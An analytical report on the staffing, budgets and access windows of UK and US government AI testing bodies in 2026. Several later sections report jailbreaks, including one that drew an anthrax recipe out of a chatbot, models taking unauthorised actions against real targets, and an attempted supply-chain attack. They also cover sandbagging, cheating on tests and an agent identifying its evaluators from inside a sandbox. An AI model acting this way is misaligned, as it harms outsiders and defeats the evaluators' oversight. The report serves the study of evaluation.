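In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, and the UK institute published its findings on the model six days later. The institute probably had access before the announcement, since six days is less than its own scheme allows for the tests, checks and report in the light tier. The publication date doesn't establish when that access began or how long the tests took.

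Mythos was also not under the usual pressure of a public launch. According to a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal (2026), Anthropic considered the model too powerful for a public release. It gave access to a handful of large technology and financial companies, and in early June extended it to 150 more organisations. In a staged release, testers can keep working for weeks while the public still has no access. "Before release" can therefore mean before the first companies get access or before the public does, and the time testers are given can be short by the first definition but long by the second.

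Testing also continues after release. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes cyber evaluations by the UK institute in July 2026 involving Anthropic's Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had begun to release in late June. The institute counted 19 unauthorised actions in which the models targeted real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

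In its 2024 post, the institute described a more thorough approach, in which it would test models during training if they overtook the previous best, after major updates, and whenever outsiders found new ways to improve their performance. Testers would have a series of shorter access windows instead of one, at least some of them well before a company was ready to launch.

### Executive Order 14409 and the 30 days

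Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, specifies how long the US government could have access to a frontier model, but not how long testing should take. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under that framework, according to the order's text in the Federal Register, a developer could ask the government to determine whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model", give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help the government choose trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, to get the model early.

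The 30 days count back from the date the developer plans to release the model to those other trusted partners. Some news reports have treated that date as the public release date, but the public release may come later. The order doesn't require the government to stop testing when the partners get access, so its testers could have more than 30 days before the public release.

The review period also starts only after the government has run its classified cyber benchmark and used the result to decide whether the model is covered. The order sets no time limit for either step, so for a company the whole procedure could take longer than a month even if the review itself did not.

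The signed order's 30-day maximum was a compromise. In May, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described a draft under which companies would share models at least 90 days before public release. Under the signed order, a company could comply by giving the government one week. The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, citing The Information and other outlets, reported that companies had wanted to cut the period to 14 days.

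Measured against the British tiers, the choice between these numbers matters a good deal:

- Fourteen days would cover a standard test but leave no time for an elevated one.
- Thirty days would cover light and standard tests one after the other, with 11 to 20 days left over. Experts could make a start on full red teaming, though perhaps not finish it.
- Ninety days would cover all three tiers in sequence, even on the longest of the estimates above, with about a month left for checking and reporting.

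David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, had objected to the 90 days. Insurance Journal quoted him as calling the change "a game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying new models. That is true only if companies normally have a model ready to share a month before launch. The GPT-5 dates are some evidence that they do, since METR had a version 28 days before release. But that was the first version METR received, and others could have followed. If the government wants the finished model, 30 days of review may well delay the launch.

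John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, raised a more basic problem in the same report. He could not see what the government would do with a model it received 30 days early, whereas a software company that learns of a security flaw early can use the time to fix it. Part of the answer is in the order, under which agencies and infrastructure operators could use capable models to find security flaws in their own systems. That work is separate from evaluation and could leave less of the 30 days for it.

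The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the arrangement could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria covered too few models, or the review was too short to identify risks. It did not say how long a review would need to be.

The order does not replace the US centre's own agreements with companies. Those agreements cover access to major new models before and after release, with no published time limit, and are not restricted to models that pass a cyber benchmark. A model could in principle go through both procedures.

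On 25 June, before the framework existed, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI opened a limited preview the next day. By 8 July the administration had cleared a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The preview therefore lasted about 12 days longer than OpenAI had wanted. It is not known how much testing officials did in that time or how long they had the model beforehand.

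The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued that this was in effect licensing. Two weeks earlier the Commerce Department had placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and forced them out of public use, so OpenAI had good reason to agree to a request. If that reading is right, the 30-day limit is weaker than it looks, because the order caps only the period of access under the framework, and officials can still ask a company to hold a model back for longer. However, GPT-5.6 is only one case, and the 12 days in that case were well under the limit.

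### What is known of the August framework

The agencies finished the framework by their deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), and officials went through it with companies at the White House on 4 August. The text was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public knows about it only from people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

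Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August gives the fullest account of the framework. The framework covers models that are closed, have state-of-the-art abilities and pose risks to national security, but it does not clearly define the last two conditions. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Officials from various parts of the administration would carry out each review, with no single office in charge.

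For the 30-day testing period, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testing a nearly finished model avoids the trouble that the early version of o1 caused, and the findings are more likely to hold for the version that people will use. But the company then has little time to fix any problems the evaluators find, and the review is more likely to delay the launch.

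The framework also requires companies or agencies to keep the models in high-security environments during the review, log who uses them and limit employees' access. Nolan took this to mean that a company's own staff might be unable to use their new model freely while the government examined it. If so, each day of review would slow the work of engineers who rely on the latest model, which would give their company a reason to offer fewer than 30 days. Strict security could also slow evaluators if they have to move their tools into a closed environment before they can start.

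### Whether American or British testers go first

When two governments want to test the same model, the order in which they get it can matter as much as how long each has to test it. In 2024 the two institutes shared results and worked in parallel. In 2026 the White House wanted American agencies to go first.

Politico first reported the September 2026 request, according to *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The companies did not object, and Anthropic restricted the UK institute's access to a new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. The administration gave two reasons for the request. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the first as "Because they're American companies". The second was that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies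 shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

How long the British wait depends on which of those reasons applies. If American evaluators only want to test the model first, the wait ends when the Americans finish testing. If the aim is to secure American systems, it ends when engineers have fixed the flaws that the model can exploit, which could take longer than any of the tests.

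Testing in sequence also takes longer than testing in parallel. A full 30-day American review followed by a standard British test would take 37 to 44 days, compared with 30 if they ran at the same time. If the company refused to postpone its launch, the UK institute would get only the time left after the American review, which might be none. The three institutes that tested Llama compared methods and caught each other's mistakes while they could still rerun a test, and evaluators working in sequence would lose the chance to do this.

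The administration dropped the request in October. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again give Britain early access, and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported this the next day. By then, at least 16 days had passed since the request was first reported, which is longer than a standard test should take or the two weeks METR had with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

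The reversal restored British access but did not settle which government gets models first. In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that nobody outside the process knew whether foreign governments could count as trusted partners. If they can, Britain gets the model only after the 30 days end, because the order gives the US government access before the other partners. On 13 October, two days after the Telegraph's report, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed as unknown whether the framework rules out sharing models with other governments.

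## Staff, budgets and the number of models tested

Both governments need available evaluators, whether they test a model at the same time or one after the other. Neither publishes how many evaluators it has, but both disclose more about their budgets, which allows a rough estimate of staff numbers.

### Budgets

The AI Security Institute puts its funding at £66 million per financial year, and it also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of government computing. In January 2025, TIME reported public funding of £100 million, and The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported £360 million, but neither gave the period covered. At £66 million a year, £360 million would last about five and a half years, so it must be a multi-year total. The £100 million may be one too, in which case the lower annual figure for 2026 does not indicate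 a cut.

Congress set aside $10 million for the US centre from the $1.85 billion it gave NIST for the 2026 fiscal year, according to a letter from U.S. House members (2026). NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts the centre's base budget at $11 million. The centre also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, counts half the loan towards 2026 and puts the centre's total for that year at about $15 million.

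The loan explains why published comparisons of the two budgets disagree. ABC News reports that the US centre gets about one-eighth of the British budget, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the UK institute's funding at almost six times the US centre's. At the exchange rate The New York Times used, the UK institute's £66 million is $88 million, which is 8.8 times $10 million and 5.9 times $15 million.

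The loan period ended with the fiscal year on 30 September 2026, so without new money the centre has about a third less than it had the year before. The Trump administration asked Congress to raise the centre's funding to $27 million for 2027. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides, gives the figure as $28 million, apparently because it includes the inflation adjustment for all of NIST's AI work. A House bill would raise the funding to $20 million, according to Transformer. In November ABC News still reported the allocation as $10 million.

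### Headcount

The UK institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, plus teams for policy, operations and strategy. The New York Times put the whole staff at roughly 100. Both figures can be about right if the other teams are small. The Institute for Progress gives a ratio of six to ten technical employees per support employee, in line with the UK institute and METR. At that ratio, 100 technical staff would mean a total staff of 110 to 117.

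There seems to be no public headcount for late 2024. The nearest figure is from February of that year, when Bhatti (2024) said in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, that the institute and the government's AI Policy Directorate together had roughly 200 officials. Bhatti did not say how many of them worked at the institute.

The US centre publishes no headcount for either date, but NIST's budget gives an upper limit. All of NIST's AI work took 67 full-time equivalents (one is a person working full time for a year) in fiscal 2025, which began in October 2024, and the 2026 plan has 82. Other parts of NIST do some of that work, so the centre's own staff must be smaller.

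The Institute for Progress estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, plus about 30% for other overheads, contracts and computing, for a total of roughly $454,000 each. At that rate, $10 million would support 22 people and $15 million would support 33. NIST has requested $16.05 million for 25 full-time equivalents, or $642,000 each. Its figure is higher partly because it includes new equipment. At NIST's rate, the $11 million base would support only 17 people.

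An estimate of 17 to 33 staff fits Transformer's statement that the UK institute has more than three times as many people, since a third of the UK's 100 to 117 is 33 to 39. The estimate is based on budgets and leaves out anyone whose salary another organisation pays.

| | UK institute, 2024 | UK institute, 2026 | US centre, late 2024 | US centre, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | £100m, period unknown | £66m a year | About a tenth of the £100m, according to TIME | $10m to $11m a year, or about $15m with the loan |
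| All staff | Fewer than 200 in February | About 100 to 117 | Unknown, at most 67 full-time equivalents | Unknown, perhaps 17 to 33 |
| Technical staff | Unknown | More than 100 | Unknown | Unknown |

Most of the British institute's £66 million budget must go on things other than staff, such as computing, grants and outside work, though the institute does not publish a breakdown. According to The New York Times, employees other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year. If all 117 people earned that much, salaries would come to £17 million, about a quarter of the budget, before pensions and other employment costs.

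### Staff who never appear as evaluators

The New York Times watched part of a test in London in May 2026. Four experts were trying to get a chatbot to give them instructions for making anthrax. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually gave them a recipe. The same red team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest model. A count of evaluators would include those four, but it might miss whoever runs the computers and whoever wrote the algorithm, if that was someone else.

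NIST's request for 2027 is the best guide to the mix of people such work needs, because it lists 34 new posts for the US centre by job title:

| Type of post | Number |
|---|---|
| AI evaluations scientists | 5 |
| Senior cyber offence specialists | 2 |
| AI research scientists | 5 |
| Other research engineers or scientists | 4 |
| Computer, data and physical scientists | 7 |
| "Members of technical staff" | 2 |
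| IT specialists | 3 |
| AI standards architect | 1 |
| Managers, analysts and support staff | 5 |

Counting only the staff in the first two rows as testers gives 7 people out of 34. Counting everyone except the IT, standards and management posts gives 25, and the broader count may be reasonable because a research scientist may well spend half the year on evaluations. This difference alone can put any estimate of effort based on headcount off by a factor of more than three.

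Some of the engineering is a large project that isn't part of any single model's assessment. According to a presentation by NIST (2026), the centre's staff built a replica of Google's office software from scratch to test how vulnerable AI agents are to prompt injection, and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files and data points. They also built a system that automatically searches for stronger attacks, because standard tests often make models look more robust than they are.

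In March 2026 the subject experts in the TRAINS taskforce came from the centre, the Departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. The members' agencies presumably pay their salaries, and NIST has not published how many hours they work on the taskforce. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also lists guest researcher arrangements as an alternative to a federal job. Under other agreements, outside organisations including METR, Scale, the research institute RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio give the centre resources such as private benchmarks and proprietary data.

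Judging by the budget, contractors are the largest group missing from the staff counts. Of the $16.05 million increase, NIST would spend $5.08 million on pay and benefits for the new employees and $5.10 million on research contracts and other services from outside the government. If contractors cost no more than employees, the $5.10 million would pay for another 25 people for a year. Contractors usually cost more, and some of these services will have nothing to do with testing, so the true figure is probably well below 25.

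Testing also requires security staff to protect unreleased models and run the classified environments where some tests take place, but neither body gives a number for them.

### Research other than testing

The share of staff who do research other than testing is unknown for both bodies. The UK government wrote in December 2025 that the institute's testing team was the biggest of any government-backed AI body, but did not give the team's size (UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*).

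The institute's research areas suggest that the share is substantial. Its work on cyber misuse and safeguards is largely testing, but its work on alignment (getting AI systems to behave as intended), control and societal resilience is largely not. The institute is also putting together more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers. Other teams mix testing with other work. In July 2025 the institute was hiring for work on criminal misuse of AI, which UKTN (2025) described as covering risk modelling, technical research and interventions. The advertised posts included an engineer to run evaluations and a workstream lead.

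For the US centre there is a plan, though not a record. The Institute for Progress worked out what the centre would need to carry out everything the Trump administration's AI Action Plan asks of it. Before support staff, computing and contracts, the bill came to $52 million a year:

- $24.6 million to develop evaluations and standards
- $13.7 million to monitor AI progress and run evaluations
- $10.2 million to share findings, coordinate with industry and work on international standards
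- $3.5 million to bring AI expertise into government

Even in a centre with all the money it wanted, only about a quarter of this spending would go on running tests and on analysts who follow foreign AI. Building the tests would cost more than running them, but the exact split is uncertain because the first item also includes standards, such as rules for secure data centres.

### The hours spent building tests

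Of the two, only the UK institute has given any figure for the work of building tests. In November 2024, Ilott and Leung, its director and chief technology officer, wrote in *Our First Year* that its test suites had taken "thousands of hours".

Taken literally, that means roughly 2,000 to 10,000 hours. At 40 hours a week, this is 50 to 250 person-weeks, or one to five people working for a year. That seems low for tests in cyber operations, chemistry and biology, autonomous agents, safeguards and effects on society. A team of 30 would work about 58,000 hours in a 48-week year. A handful of people may have built the test suites while the others did different work, but the phrase is more likely loose wording in an anniversary post, so the figure is better treated as a minimum.

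It also leaves out work by others, such as the software tasks from METR. Ilott and Leung also mention a bounty for outsiders who devised new evaluations. The American figure for building tests is missing.

### Departures and vacancies

A small body loses a lot of capacity when a few people leave. In February 2025, reports emerged that the administration was about to dismiss up to 500 probationary employees across NIST. Most of the US centre's staff were still on probation, which usually lasts for the first year of a federal job. The dismissals might have put an end to the centre, according to Meyer (2025) in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*. The centre's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had announced her departure two weeks before these reports.

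The centre survived, and budget figures suggest that NIST's AI work avoided the worst of the cuts. Posts in NIST's research programmes fell from 2,675 in fiscal 2025 to 2,450 in 2026, while posts in AI rose from 81 to 93. Not all the AI posts were filled, and the 81 in 2025 provided only 67 full-time equivalents of work. There are no separate figures for the centre.

Its leadership has changed repeatedly since then. In April 2026 the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, according to Transformer. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, Axios reported. The head of NIST has also been acting director since Fall resigned. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to a report in The Information that Reuters summarised. If the centre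 has 17 to 33 people, those three make up about 9% to 18% of its staff. ABC News mentions other departures but doesn't say how many.

The UK institute has been steadier, though it too has only an interim director, Adam Beaumont. In July 2026 the new government of Andy Burnham decided to disband the institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Computer Weekly quoted Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, as warning that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, "equivalent to three generations of frontier AI models". He wanted assurances that the institute would keep up its momentum.

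Pay makes it hard for either body to fill posts. The UK ceiling of £145,000 is about $195,000. NIST has requested $144,000 to $169,000 for each of the new scientists and engineers, but the Institute for Progress thinks the centre needs to offer about $195,000 or more to attract them. AI companies pay far more. According to The New York Times, many of the UK institute's staff gave up pay packages worth millions, and some called their time there a "tour of duty". These staff may not stay long. Neither body publishes its turnover or its number of vacancies.

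### How many models they have tested

The UK institute evaluated 16 models in its first year, according to Ilott and Leung. This is the firmest count for either body, but it combines tests that companies arranged with the institute and the regular tests it runs on publicly available models to assess the current frontier. Ilott and Leung did not say how many of the 16 fell into each group.

TIME counted at least three models that the institute tested before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The number is four if the June and October versions of Sonnet count separately. There is no public evidence that the other 12 or 13 were tested before release. Some could have been included in the total because they served as reference models in other tests, as four did in the o1 tests. The institute therefore carried out at least three full pre-release assessments that year, and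 quite possibly not many more.

Some sources say the institute had tested more than 30 models by December 2025, but this is hard to confirm. The government's announcement that month of the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summed up two years of testing, does not include a count. If the total is right, the institute tested at least 15 more models in the roughly 13 months after its first anniversary, about the same pace as before.

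The institute may now run more of its tests before release. In July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that it already received early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). "Core" presumably excludes smaller models and minor updates. Narayan did not say how many models this covered, and the institute lost some of that access for 17 days in the autumn.

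NIST reported that the US centre had done more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, including some of advanced models that had not been released. That is about 18 a year over the 27 months since NIST set up the centre, or about 24 a year if the centre did nearly all of them after signing its first agreements in August 2024.

Either rate is higher than the UK institute's 16, even though the American body has perhaps a third of the staff. The American evaluators are unlikely to be that much faster, so the gap probably arises because the UK institute counted models and NIST counted evaluations. NIST might count a cyber test and a biology test of the same model as two evaluations, or count a retest after release as another.

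The American total also includes a lot of lighter work. NIST's March presentation lists automated tests of general abilities, such as mathematics and software engineering, and "rapid-fire" evaluations of Chinese models separately from the national security evaluations that draw on other agencies. The Chinese models are often open, so testers have no access window. The centre evaluated one of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026 and later assessed GLM-5.2, which the company Z.ai had released on 16 June. Only two American pre-release tests, those of the upgraded Sonnet and o1, have a full public report.

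NIST's budget submission also gives the number of reports the centre expects to publish. With its existing money, it planned four a year in 2027 and 2028 and five a year after that; with the increase, eight in 2027, ten in 2028 and twelve a year from 2029. If the centre published four reports a year and carried out 18 to 24 evaluations, the public would see about one in five. The targets are for "rapid testing and evaluation reports", so they don't show how many full pre-release assessments the centre can manage.

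Those plans may already be out of date. In June 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer, and on 26 June Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote to two White House officials to ask about reports of the order. The centre continued testing, and in July it and the UK institute jointly evaluated Kimi K3, a Chinese model, according to a letter from Representative Khanna (2026) to the Commerce Department. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

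Transformer compared the US centre unfavourably with the UK institute because the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the institute and none found by the centre. The centre has a third of the institute's staff, so it would be expected to find fewer. It may also have reported some to the companies privately.

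## Whether each test is becoming more or less work

The UK institute had more than 30 technical staff in May 2024, according to its blog, and has roughly three times as many now, but the pace of its testing hardly changed in its first two years. *Frontier AI Trends Report* (D'Cruz, Pearson and colleagues, 2025) confirms that the institute tested more than 30 systems in that period. The growth in staff may mean that each assessment became more work, but many of the new staff may do other research, and some probably joined after those two years. Neither institute publishes its staff hours per test, so the trend has to be inferred from changes in particular kinds of work.

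### What software has taken over

Evaluators no longer need to write their own software to run a test. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes Inspect, the UK institute's free framework, as widely adopted. The institute has also given away dozens of ready-made evaluations since November 2024 and parts of the software it uses for its own research since June 2026.

Language models do much of the grading. When the institute asks a model to write a laboratory protocol, for example, an automatic judge built from two grading models scores the answer out of ten. Experts still have to write the marking scheme, and the institute had some of the protocols tested in a real laboratory to make sure the scores were meaningful. D'Cruz and colleagues said that checking the automatic graders was a significant focus of their work.

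Software also helps evaluators read test transcripts. The UK institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a systematic analysis of 6,390 transcripts, many of them dozens of pages long, which found refusals and faulty use of tools. Reading them all by hand would take 1,065 hours, or about 27 person-weeks, even at a fast pace of ten minutes each. Evaluators used to read only a sample, so the software lets them check far more transcripts for perhaps the same effort, rather than saving them 27 person-weeks. The institute has since released two tools for this work, Inspect Scout and Transect, but has not published any estimate of the hours they save.

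The only measured saving is in computing. Staff at the institute improved the agent software around one leading model, which then needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach a 25% success rate on a set of practice cyber tasks. The new software also raised the model's best score by nearly ten percentage points. But the improvement took two weeks of concentrated elicitation experiments by an unknown number of people. The computing saved justifies that staff time only if later models can use the same software.

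Testing a model still typically takes METR at least one to two weeks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Staff follow much the same steps as the two institutes did in 2024, with six attempts at each task in the main set, or about 1,000 attempts in all. These could in theory finish in about a day, but equipment breaks or a task needs fixing, and staff have to restart. Language models and keyword searches flag attempts that may involve cheating, staff look for others by hand, and several reviewers check whatever has been flagged.

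The UK institute gave the same one to two weeks for a light, automated test in 2024. METR's tasks are longer than most of the questions in a light test, so testers may have used two years of better tools to run harder tests rather than quicker ones. Faster computers would not help much, because a trouble-free evaluation would be only a day shorter even if the 1,000 attempts took no time.

### More computing for each attempt

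In the 2024 tests, the limit on the length of each attempt barely affected Sonnet's cyber score, but such limits matter much more now. In March 2026, the UK institute and the security company Irregular reported in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that testers need to give recent models large token budgets to measure what they can do. A token budget is the maximum amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model may process during an attempt.

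The institute followed this up in July with *More compute, more capability*. Its researchers tested frontier models on cyber operations, software engineering, mathematics, academic knowledge and healthcare, at budgets from low to very high. At each budget they recorded the models' success rate, reliability and efficiency, and how difficult a task they could complete.

On the institute's own cyber tasks, success rose steadily with the token budget. Around 8% of the tasks took models at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took up to 50 million. Models needed at least 30 million tokens to complete a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The researchers also estimated time horizons for cyber tasks, using a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. For the best current models, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens, the limit the institute had used in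 earlier work, and about 14 hours with 50 million. Across models released over the past year, the horizon's upward trend was about 60% steeper at the higher budget. An evaluator who kept the old limit would therefore underrate the newest models most.

Extra computing helped most on tasks where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running the code it has written. It did not help on HealthBench, the healthcare test, where every model's score levelled off within its usual computing budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the technical paper behind the study, adds that when a score stops rising, the limit may be either the model or the way the evaluators set up the test. Evaluators have to try another set-up to tell which.

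Ten attempts at each of the institute's 47 cyber challenges from 2024 would use at most 1.2 billion tokens at the old token limit and 23.5 billion at the new one. Successful attempts stop early, so the real totals would be lower.

Attempts that use more tokens also take more time, and more computers can't speed up a single attempt because each step depends on the one before. Suppose the model writes one token in 20 and reads the rest, and that it writes 50 tokens a second. Both numbers are guesses. An attempt that used the full 2.5 million tokens would take about 40 minutes, and one that used 50 million would take 14 hours. Either fits easily into a two-week access window, even if a fault forces the evaluators to start again. But the institute mentions a recent model that used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. At the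 same speed, a billion-token attempt would take eleven and a half days, so the evaluators would have no time to repeat it.

Token budgets will probably have to keep rising. Across 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, the institute found that a task that takes a skilled human twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. It had earlier estimated that the length of cyber task models can manage doubles every 4.7 months. If both patterns hold, the token budget for the longest tasks a model can manage rises by a factor of three and a half to six each year. Newer models solve some tasks with fewer tokens than older ones, which would slow the increase.

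Almost none of this is staff time, except for reading the extra transcripts. The institute is also trying to predict high-budget results from lower-budget runs, but says it is an open question whether this can work. Another of its tools, optstop, stops testing a task once the estimate is precise enough.

### Replacing tests that models have outgrown

Models are scoring higher on the existing tests. The best ones completed just over 10% of the UK institute's apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and 50% by late 2025. In 2024, they were already outscoring people with doctorates on the institute's open-ended biology and chemistry questions.

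METR has too few long software tasks to measure the most capable models precisely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, from March 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 was estimated to complete tasks of about 12 hours half the time. The margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because few of the tasks were long enough to be hard for the model. Since May, METR has warned that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

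Longer tasks take more work to build mainly because evaluators need to know how long people take to do them. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of its tasks. Having three people attempt each of 20 one-hour tasks would take 60 hours in total. With 40-hour tasks, it would take 2,400 hours, or 60 person-weeks, before any model had attempted one. According to a forum comment on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, the work on human times for METR's earlier tasks took several researcher-years, and the set was still incomplete. METR has avoided some of this work by using experts' estimates instead of measured times, which Cotra gives as one reason the results for long tasks are so noisy.

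New tasks also mean testing old models again, since scores on different task sets aren't comparable. When METR enlarged its set in January 2026, it made new estimates for 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left out the rest partly because some were no longer available or would have needed major changes to their tools.

In November 2026 METR published another update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. It added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs themselves. Automatic grading works best when an answer is plainly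 right or wrong. As models master tasks of that kind, evaluators move on to work that people have to judge, and lose some of the time that automatic grading saved.

The same task is the best evidence on whether AI can take over building tests. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, yet newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These findings are hard to reconcile, but both imply that an expert still has to decide what to test. AI could already be saving a lot of time on the rest of the job, such as writing the code or filling a simulated office with files as the US centre did, but no one seems to have measured this.

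### Getting past stronger safeguards

Press reports often say that models have become 40 times harder to jailbreak. The figure comes from D'Cruz and colleagues and compares two unnamed models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The UK institute measured how long an expert took to find a universal jailbreak (one that works across many kinds of harmful request) for questions about biological misuse. This took 10 minutes on the older model, where a publicly known weakness was enough, and more than seven hours on the newer one, which required a new attack. The attacks succeeded at similar rates, getting past the safeguards 98% of the time on the older model and 89% on the newer one.

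The factor of 40 comes from one pair of models in one of the most heavily defended domains. The institute found much less progress elsewhere, and basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some very recent systems. It has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the factor to safeguard testing as a whole or to project it forward another six months.

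The increase in staff time is also smaller than it sounds, since seven hours is less than a fifth of a person-week. The institute's red team spent six hours on OpenAI's newest model in the spring of 2026, which suggests that the time had not risen sharply by then, although the domain was different. If each of five domains took an expert seven hours, the total would be 35 hours, still under one person-week.

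These hours cover only the search for an attack that works. Testers also have to check how widely it works and explain it to the company. If the company fixes the weakness, somebody has to look for another. When a search has failed for seven hours, it is harder to know whether to stop, because the next hour might still succeed. As safeguards improve, testers will spend more of their time on searches with no clear end, and few people have the skill to do them.

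The institute has also automated part of this work. In February 2026 it announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The announcement gave no comparison of expert hours with and without the technique, and experts had to invent the technique itself.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may follow its rules more carefully than it would with ordinary users, or hide an ability by doing badly on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. D'Cruz and colleagues found that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but in December 2025 they had no evidence that any model had tried it unprompted. In its *February 2026 progress report*, METR warned that capable models may moderate their performance in evaluations, and said it had improved its automatic monitors for cheating and deliberate underperformance.

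Hiding the signs of a test is difficult. In April 2026 the UK institute put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) on its research platform. Despite the staff's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Evaluators can check whether it matters that a model recognizes a test by running the same task with and without the telltale signs and comparing the results. This at least doubles the number of attempts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in success from 50% to 40%, they need roughly 390 attempts at each version, even if every attempt counts as independent evidence. Ten attempts at each of 47 challenges, or 470 in total, would be just about enough to detect a ten-point effect but would often miss a smaller one. Software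 can run the extra attempts, but someone still has to write a version that passes for real use and read the transcripts where the results differ.

Reviewers also do this sort of reading because models cheat on tests. The institute reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. How reviewers treat attempts that involve cheating can change a result enormously, as it did with METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

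### Isolating test environments

After agents took unauthorised actions during the UK institute's July 2026 cyber evaluations, evaluators also had to stop models from using dangerous abilities on outsiders during a test. Until then, they had worried mainly about measuring those abilities accurately.

The institute's blog describes some of the work that followed. Staff published an incident report and then, in late September, a new evaluation that tested GPT-6 Astra in simulations for unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that other people rely on). On 1 October they described security changes to their testing environment and the work that remained. On 23 October they published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack. The entries don't give hours or costs, but four projects in roughly three months is a noticeable share of capacity for a body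 with about 100 technical staff.

Much of the work of isolation doesn't have to be repeated for each model, since one secure environment can serve many, but isolation still adds work to each test. Evaluators have to bring their tools inside, set up access controls for an unreleased model, and replace any real website the agent would have used with an imitation. As models improve, evaluators also have to recheck that the environment can contain them. AI can do some of this checking. The institute published a benchmark in March 2026 that measures whether agents can break out of their sandboxes, and in July it described using frontier models to search its own platform for security mistakes.

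Cutting an agent off from the internet and giving it imitation websites probably makes a test harder to disguise, because the agent has more clues that its surroundings are artificial. Evaluators can make the imitations more convincing, but that takes more engineering.

### The work that still needs experts

The most automated parts of testing are launching attempts, marking answers that a program can check, and searching transcripts for obvious faults. Staff effort per attempt has almost certainly fallen in these areas, but attempts have become longer and more numerous. Experts still have to elicit models' capabilities, attack new safeguards, judge whether a suspicious success was genuine, and write tests that the next model won't pass immediately. Cyber and biology specialists are especially hard to replace, because a general software engineer may not notice that a plausible answer is wrong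 or that a simulated attack is unrealistic.

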